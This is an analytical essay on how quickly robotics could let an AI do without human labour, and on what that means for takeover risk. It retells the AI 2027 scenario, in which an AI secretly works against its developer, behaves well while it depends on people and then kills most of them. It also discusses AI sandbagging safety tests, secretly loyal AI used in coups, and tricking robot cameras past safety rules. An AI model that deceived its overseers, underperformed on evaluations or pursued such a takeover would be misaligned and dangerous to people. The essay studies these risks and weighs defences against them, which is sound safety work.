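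Suppose the world has 100,000 capable robots and an AI wants 100 million. That is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. At one year per doubling it takes ten years. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the first three take a year each, the next three take six months each, the next three take three months each and the last takes six weeks:

$$3(1) + 3\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right) + 3\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right) + \tfrac{1}{8} \approx 5.4 \text{ years}$$

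The table shows how the total changes with the first doubling time and the rate of acceleration.

| First doubling takes | No acceleration | Growth rate doubles every five doublings | Every three doublings | Every doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 years | 3.8 years | 2.7 years | 1 year |
| 1 year | 10 years | 7.5 years | 5.4 years | 2 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 15 years | 10.8 years | 4 years |
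| 5 years | 50 years | 37.5 years | 26.9 years | 10 years |

The total time depends heavily on the first doubling time, because every later doubling scales with it. In the 5.4-year case, the first three doublings take more than half the time, while the AI still has fewer than a million robots. Faster growth later therefore can't make up for an error in the starting estimate.

All these totals depend on robots being able to do every job involved. If robots do 95% of the work and people do the rest, then after a thousandfold increase the human share alone is 50 times the entire original workload. A shortage of people would stop growth long before that point. This is the main reason growth could be much slower with nearly complete automation than with complete automation.

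The totals also assume that every essential machine multiplies as fast as the robots. If the output of chipmaking equipment grew by only 20% a year, it would take about 38 years to grow a thousandfold. Robots could then outnumber the chips available to control them. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that some type of machinery with a worse experience curve could hold back the rest.

They are less worried about raw materials. Shortages have never capped economic growth, they write, because people found substitutes, used less or mined more. That history is reassuring over the long run, but much less so over a few years. An economy that grows by 3% a year takes 23 years to double, which leaves plenty of time to open a mine. One that doubled every few months would need new mines sooner than they could be opened.

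The doubling time also depends on how much of the output goes back into growth. If half the robots make houses and consumer goods, the doubling time roughly doubles. A company with customers would probably use many of its robots to make things for them. An AI that had already taken over and wanted to expand could use nearly all of its robots to make more machines.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra wrote at the start of 2026 that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and would more likely than not exist within ten. In their debate, Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

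Lee bases much of this on watching simpler robots spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's wheeled robots delivered lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has since grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee doesn't think the hardware needed a major breakthrough. He suspects that thin profits and the need for repairs and human helpers slowed the company down. Waymo now has working driverless cars, but Lee expects it to take years to replace most taxis because it has to build factories and get regulatory approval.

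Cotra expects the AI industry to adopt AI much faster. In her original post, she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption by more than a couple of years after AI had the necessary abilities. She argues that the industry sells few of its machines to ordinary consumers and that its companies already try to automate their own research. If a supplier moved too slowly, an AI company could take over that part of production itself. By the time AI could do every job, earlier AI systems would already be running much of the industry, so upgrading them would be quick.

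Starship is a weak comparison for this kind of demand, because a sandwich delivery earns very little and AI companies will pay a lot for more chips. Waymo's cars also have to share public roads with people, which a robot in a closed factory doesn't. But Lee's point about building and repairing machines still applies, since even a company with plenty of money has to do some construction. A couple of years seems too short to automate mines and power stations built for human workers.

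The two disagree less about the speed of manufacturing than their dates suggest. In the debate with Cotra, Lee's 10 to 20 years is the time from a first prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. That fits output doubling about once a year from today's level, which is close to Davidson and Hadshar's estimate without acceleration. Market forecasts imply similar growth, with yearly output doubling about every 13 to 16 months. Smart Analytics Global expects humanoid shipments to rise from 60,000 in 2026 to half a million in 2030, and Bank of America expects them to rise from 90,000 to 1.2 million.

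If shipments started at 50,000 in 2026 and doubled every year, companies would have made about 51 million humanoids by the end of 2035, when Cotra's ten years run out. That might be enough bodies for the "millions" she thinks an AI civilisation would need. Production could therefore plausibly grow fast enough for her forecast, but those robots would also have to become capable workers well before 2036, and the rest of the industry would have to automate at the same time. Lee's median, by contrast, leaves 30 to 40 years before the 10 to 20 years of scaling up begin. Most of the gap between their forecasts therefore comes from how long they expect it to take to develop a robot worth mass-producing.

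Another reason Cotra forecasts an early date is that superintelligent AI might develop tiny biological machines before ordinary robots are good enough. So slow progress in humanoid robots would count only partly against her forecast.

### What chip workers know

Even 51 million capable robots would need the knowledge to do the work. Cotra expects profit to motivate companies to train AI on chip workers' *tacit knowledge*, the skills and details that nobody has fully written down.

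Lee isn't sure that automating a chip factory would be profitable. The company would save on salaries, but he questions whether the factory would produce many more chips. He thinks its owners have probably automated most of the routine work already, and that people remain mainly because machines sometimes need fixing. Cotra replies that the profit would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, can easily supply. Collier adds that attempts to build factories in America keep running into a shortage of workers with the right training.

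Lee accepts that more factories would be profitable, but suggests that companies may not build them because the necessary knowledge is hard to transfer. If so, this could help either side, because the knowledge would be harder for an AI to get but the reward for getting it would be much greater.

A chip factory depends on thousands of products from other companies, and Collier points out that few of those companies have as much reason to automate every odd job. But Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover most of these jobs at once. She argues that developers trained one language model on a very broad range of text instead of building separate models for coding, essays and history questions. Physical skills might be learned the same way.

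Today's robots give limited support for this. In the SEAR experiments, skills carried over to new tasks only where the agent had already mastered the routines they needed. Cotra's forecast depends on this carryover improving a great deal. Learning by trial and error could work well for a packaging machine that jams as soon as a setting is wrong. In a chip factory, wafers spend weeks or months going through hundreds of steps, so a wrong setting may only show up much later. If each round took two months, 30 rounds in a row would take five years. An AI could shorten this by testing many settings at once or by measuring the wafers along the way.

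### What would change their minds

Both would track how many humanoids there are and how good they are. Cotra would also like a graph of progress in robot hands and a study of how much of the work at TSMC and in power production still needs people. If general-purpose robot control stopped improving over the next couple of years, she would push back her date for the robot route.

Lee regards humanoids as the best early sign, because specialised robots usually leave some work for people. A company can automate 95 to 99% of a job with a machine bolted to the floor, then hire someone to load and repair it. Rapid progress in robotics with very few humanoids would suggest to him that people remain essential. But he says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even unimpressive ones, would be a sign that he is wrong.

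By that test, the 2026 figures should shorten his timeline somewhat. Shipments nearly quadrupled in a year even by the lowest count, and AgiBot's robots cost far less than the million-dollar prototype he described. But he also wants to see robots that owners can repair cheaply, and sales figures don't show that. According to Counterpoint, about four in five of the new humanoids entertain people, guide visitors, or help with research and data collection. A rising share of humanoids working in factories would be much stronger evidence against him, especially if customers bought more after a year of use.

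## How solved robotics would change the risk

Cotra and Lee disagree about when robots could replace human workers, but the danger also depends on what kind of AI exists by then. A hostile AI that appears decades before good robots would have to live with people until they arrive, while one that appears after robots have spread might hardly have to wait.

### Which comes first

The times in the last column are rough inferences from production figures, not published forecasts.

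| What arrives first | What a hostile AI could do at once | What it would have to wait for | Time before it could do without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very capable AI, long before good robots | Hack, earn money, recruit helpers, perhaps rule through officials | Better robots, then enough of them | Five years or more, possibly decades |
| Both within a year or two of each other | The same, and run the few robots that exist | Factories | About three to six years |
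| Widespread robots, before very capable AI | The same, and use any robot fleets it can control | Access to the fleets, and automation of the last human jobs | Possibly months |

If AI automates thinking before physical work, as Davidson and Hadshar expect, it would still need people for physical work for years after it became dangerous. Those years would help only if people could tell that the AI was hostile and could still switch it off.

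If AI and robots mature together, the time it takes to build factories would limit how fast robot production could grow. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, imagine that robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027 and that money is no obstacle. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West, so companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity. They think the world could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, compared with about 16,000 in 2025.

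If output grew smoothly from the 200,000 a year that Denain and Rivière assume for 2027, companies would have made 4.5 to 7.5 million humanoids by then. The real total would be somewhat lower because most of the growth would come late, but it would still match the "millions" of robot bodies Cotra has in mind. Denain and Rivière also assume that human engineers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots, so a very capable AI might expand production faster.

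If robots spread first, a hostile AI may not have to break into them, because owners would probably install the new AI themselves to make their robots more useful. People would have had years to write rules for robot fleets and practise shutting them down, but they might have lost the skills to manage without the machines. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a safety lab called Convergent Robotics, warn that once machines do most of the physical work in a sector, companies redesign the workplace around them, and people then forget how to do the work or maintain the equipment.

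Reality may not fit any row of the table neatly. Alt and colleagues argue that robotics can be solved for some jobs and not others, because different jobs need different abilities. An AI might find excellent warehouse robots, mediocre repair robots and no robot that can rewire an old building. Its independence would then depend on the jobs that were hardest to automate.

### The "race" ending of *AI 2027*

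The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes in detail how an AI might wait for robots before taking over. The scenario has two endings, and people lose control in the one called "race".

In a fictional scenario, a company called OpenBrain finds signs in September 2027 that its best AI researcher, an AI called Agent-4, is secretly working against it. A whistleblower tells the press in October. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 then builds a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to it. By December, Agent-5 is advising powerful politicians and military leaders. According to the scenario, that is probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

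Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup before the robot build-up starts, but it cooperates because people might still manage to shut it down. A footnote from AI Futures Project adds that people still lead in physical capabilities and have nuclear weapons, and that Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed.

In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while a Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones with few regulations. People who have lost their jobs move there to build factories, and Agent-5 directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two AIs arrange a sham peace deal and merge. In mid-2030 the merged AI decides people are in the way, kills most of them with biological weapons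 and uses drones against the survivors.

People have about three months between the first strong evidence against Agent-4 and the loss of control, and they live for another two and a half years after that. Robots affect only the second period, so someone who watched only robot production would raise the alarm too late.

In the *AI 2027* scenario, robot production reaches a million a month, or 12 million a year, at the end of 2028. Denain and Rivière think that producing more than 15 million humanoids a year would take unusual luck even at the end of 2030. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because *AI 2027* counts many kinds of robots, not just humanoids. The world already makes about 33 million wheeled robots a year, most of them vacuum cleaners.

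AI Futures Project assumes that superintelligent AI could convert factories about five times as fast as countries did in the Second World War. It also estimates that a robot economy could double in about a year or less. It bases this partly on Tesla's Shanghai factory, which probably weighs well under a million tons and makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year. This is weak evidence because the comparison leaves out the mines, steelworks and parts makers that supply the factory.

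Slower robot production would delay the attack, but people would still lose control in December 2027. If robot output doubled every year after 2028, the zones would have made over 30 million robots by mid-2030. At the pace that Denain and Rivière find plausible, with output doubling yearly after 2030, companies would reach that number of humanoids some time between mid-2032 and early 2033, so Agent-5 would have to wait two to three years longer.

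Other critics doubt that AI could become superintelligent so quickly. *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander summarises their argument in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. They expect AI to become a little more intelligent, automate a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and use the gains to improve again, in a process that takes decades. The scenario's defenders reply that better algorithms get more out of the same chips. The sceptics answer that finding those algorithms also takes computing power. If the sceptics are right, AI and robots would probably improve together, and people would have much longer to respond than in *AI 2027*.

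The authors have also revised their dates. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. *AI 2027* put a similar milestone in March 2027, about 15 months earlier. Delaying the rest of the scenario by the same amount would put the attack in autumn 2031.

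AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

### Does slow progress in robotics make people safe?

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander writes that a misaligned AI could move against people as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. Until then it would have a strong reason not to kill them, but that reason would deter only an AI that wants to survive and correctly judges how much it depends on people. An AI that overestimated what its robots could do might attack too early, kill a great many people, and eventually fail.

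While the AI depends on people, its good behaviour is also very weak evidence of good intentions. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that an AI is hostile, and a hostile AI would have a 99% chance of behaving well for as long as it needed them. After years of perfect behaviour, they should still put the chance that it is hostile at 19.8%. But in *AI 2027*, people trust the AI more with every peaceful week. Slow progress in robotics could therefore make people less careful by giving a hostile AI time to build a long, reassuring record.

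An AI that depends on people can still rule them. In the scenario, leaders keep their jobs and still approve decisions, but nearly all of these come from the AI, and the institutions people could have used to resist it gradually stop working for them.

The other reason for comfort is that a robot industry would be hard to hide. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require around 110 million square feet of factory space, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000.

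Governments might not want to stop such an industry, even though they could easily see it. Companies would build the robots openly because their labour would be valuable. Davidson and Hadshar add that a country that led in AI and robotics might quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage, so its rivals would hurry to build robots too. Lee expects local officials to ask about the purpose of a strange new factory, but in *AI 2027* they would already know its purpose and welcome it.

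Small machines are also easier to make discreetly than large ones. Output of small drones flown by video link has grown to over 2 million a year since the start of the war in Ukraine, and production began in small workshops without traditional factories. Lee's point that a global war takes heavier weapons still applies, but a coup or a campaign of assassinations might not need them.

So slow progress in robotics gives people more time before an AI could kill them without losing labor it needs, but it does little to stop the AI from gaining power over them. The delay protects people most if they use it to find out whether the AI is hostile while they can still shut it down.

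### Dangers that need far less than solved robotics

Armed drones have to reach their targets but don't need hands, so an AI that controlled many of them could do enormous harm while it still depended on people. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) reports that cheap autonomous systems that can cope with disrupted communications are transforming important aspects of warfare. This ability helps against jamming but could also make the machines harder to recall. Companies made around 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025, according to Denain and Rivière, who think 100 to 200 million a year looks achievable by the end of 2030 if demand surges.

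Machines like these could also help a small group seize power. A coup normally needs soldiers willing to take part. Alt and colleagues write that in a highly automated military, the number of people who have to agree could fall from thousands to a few at the top. They also expect ownership of robots to concentrate in a few very large companies, because running a fleet takes factories, suppliers and service centres as well as AI.

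AI Futures Project describes how a president or chief executive could prepare such a coup by making an AI secretly loyal and having it train its successors to be loyal too. Once robots and drones were stronger than the human military, whoever commanded the AI would control the country. This would be a human takeover, but if the AI later stopped obeying, the new ruler might have no human army to turn to.

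The group suggests testing military AI extensively to make sure it won't help with a coup. Developers could also train it to follow the law and stay out of genuine constitutional crises. This could help only if someone other than the leader can check the training.

Automated laboratories are another danger. Laboratory robots can work in rooms arranged for them, so they need much less dexterity than a robot that repairs old pumps. Alt and colleagues give the example of a laboratory system that makes and releases a hazardous compound, whether by accident, on purpose or on someone's orders. Coefficient Giving asks how likely "cloud labs", which run experiments for remote customers, are to create serious threats, and what controls would prevent them. Nobody seems to have good estimates yet. Human approval of risky experiments would slow research, and a reviewer might not recognise a dangerous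 order that someone had split into harmless-looking parts.

Connected robots could also be dangerous in homes and workplaces. Researchers have shown in physical trials that outsiders can sometimes get around a robot's safety rules by changing what its cameras see. If thousands of robots share the same software, one weakness could affect all of them. Today's safety standards are mostly meant to prevent harmful collisions and don't cover delayed harm, such as when a robot hands a knife to a toddler.

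### What people could track

Coefficient Giving finds that good technical work on robotics exists, but that almost nobody works out what it means for AI self-sufficiency or catastrophic risk. A few measurements would help fill this gap.

Cotra wants somebody to track the number of people the AI supply chain needs. Researchers would have to go through mines, chip factories, power stations and repair firms job by job every year or two, and companies would have to share confidential information about their staff. The count would also tend to overestimate how much the AI depends on people, because many current jobs serve customers an AI could abandon. A safety threshold based on today's workforce could therefore make the risk look dangerously low.

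The output of general-purpose robots is much easier to track, though analysts disagree about the totals. Gearbox production might give an earlier warning. Denain and Rivière assume that a typical humanoid needs six planetary gearboxes and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal gearboxes a year, enough for roughly 500,000 humanoids. If suppliers began to expand far beyond that, a surge in robots would probably follow. But new designs might use different parts, and none of these counts show whether the robots can do useful work.

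Independent testers could measure how many hours robots work without human intervention. A reliable figure would take thousands of robot-hours in ordinary workplaces, which is expensive. The average could also be high even if a few jobs still needed people. A hostile AI that controlled the robots might deliberately perform badly, as Agent-4 does on some safety research in the scenario *AI 2027*. Simulated tests would be cheaper, but Alt and colleagues expect advanced models to recognise them.

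AI agents doing robotics research without human help could give the earliest warning, because a better robot policy comes before mass production. Testers could give agents a robot and an unfamiliar task, then count the minutes of human help they need, including help setting up the task and judging success. The test requires a well-equipped laboratory. Agents could deliberately fail this test too, and a company might have better agents it hadn't shown anyone. Coefficient Giving asks why leading AI companies have been slow to work on robotics. If several of them suddenly expanded their robot laboratories, that might be informative even without test results.

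### What people could do

People could make sure they can switch robots off. Alt and colleagues point out that this is harder for robots than for software, because someone may have to visit many warehouses, hospitals and homes. Suppose a million robots had to be switched off by hand, at half an hour each including travel. Ten thousand trained people would need 50 hours each, or five ten-hour days, even if no robot resisted.

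A permanent network connection would be much faster, but it would also give hackers or a hostile AI a way in and raise privacy problems. A separate channel that could only stop the robots would be safer, though a false alarm could halt work at a hospital. Dexterous robots might also be able to remove the safety hardware from their own bodies.

Another option is to deliberately keep AI dependent on people. Coefficient Giving asks whether people could strengthen this dependence. For example, governments could require power stations and chip factories to employ human technicians with the authority to refuse an order. This would add wage costs and reduce output, and countries that automated everything would have an advantage. It would work only if there were many technicians and they kept their skills, since a hostile AI could coerce or replace a small number. Regular practice at running plants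 without AI would help them do that, but it would be expensive.

Governments could also regulate robot fleets directly. *Embodied AI* (2025) reviews policies in the US, the EU and the UK, and finds that existing rules for industrial robots and driverless vehicles don't cover all the risks. It recommends mandatory testing and certification, and clearer rules on liability for harm. Large companies could probably afford certification more easily, so requiring it could concentrate ownership further. A robot that passed its tests might also behave differently after a software update. According to Alt and colleagues, the EU's AI Act classes most advanced uses of robots as high-risk, but nobody has good technical ways to meet its requirements for monitoring and human oversight.

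Convergent Robotics wants to find such weaknesses by attacking real robots in realistic settings. This is slower and more expensive than testing in simulation. Some of what it learns could also help developers build more capable robots, so its founders plan to publish selectively.

*AI 2040* proposes the most ambitious rule, a system of tradable robot permits. As quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a critical review, the proposal would have participating countries keep AI-run industry in monitored zones and let the production of robots and AI chips grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the American cap would be 80 million robots, and a permit for one robot would cost about $200,000. The permits would be worth about $16 trillion in total, so companies and governments would have a huge incentive to cheat. The reviewer expects the limit to slow economic growth significantly and thinks it would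 be the hardest part of the agreement to negotiate.

The cap would still allow fourfold growth a year, which means doubling every six months, about as fast as humanoid production has been growing. At that rate, a million robots would become 80 million in just over three years. The permits would therefore do little to keep an AI dependent on people for long, and most of the protection would have to come from inspecting the zones.
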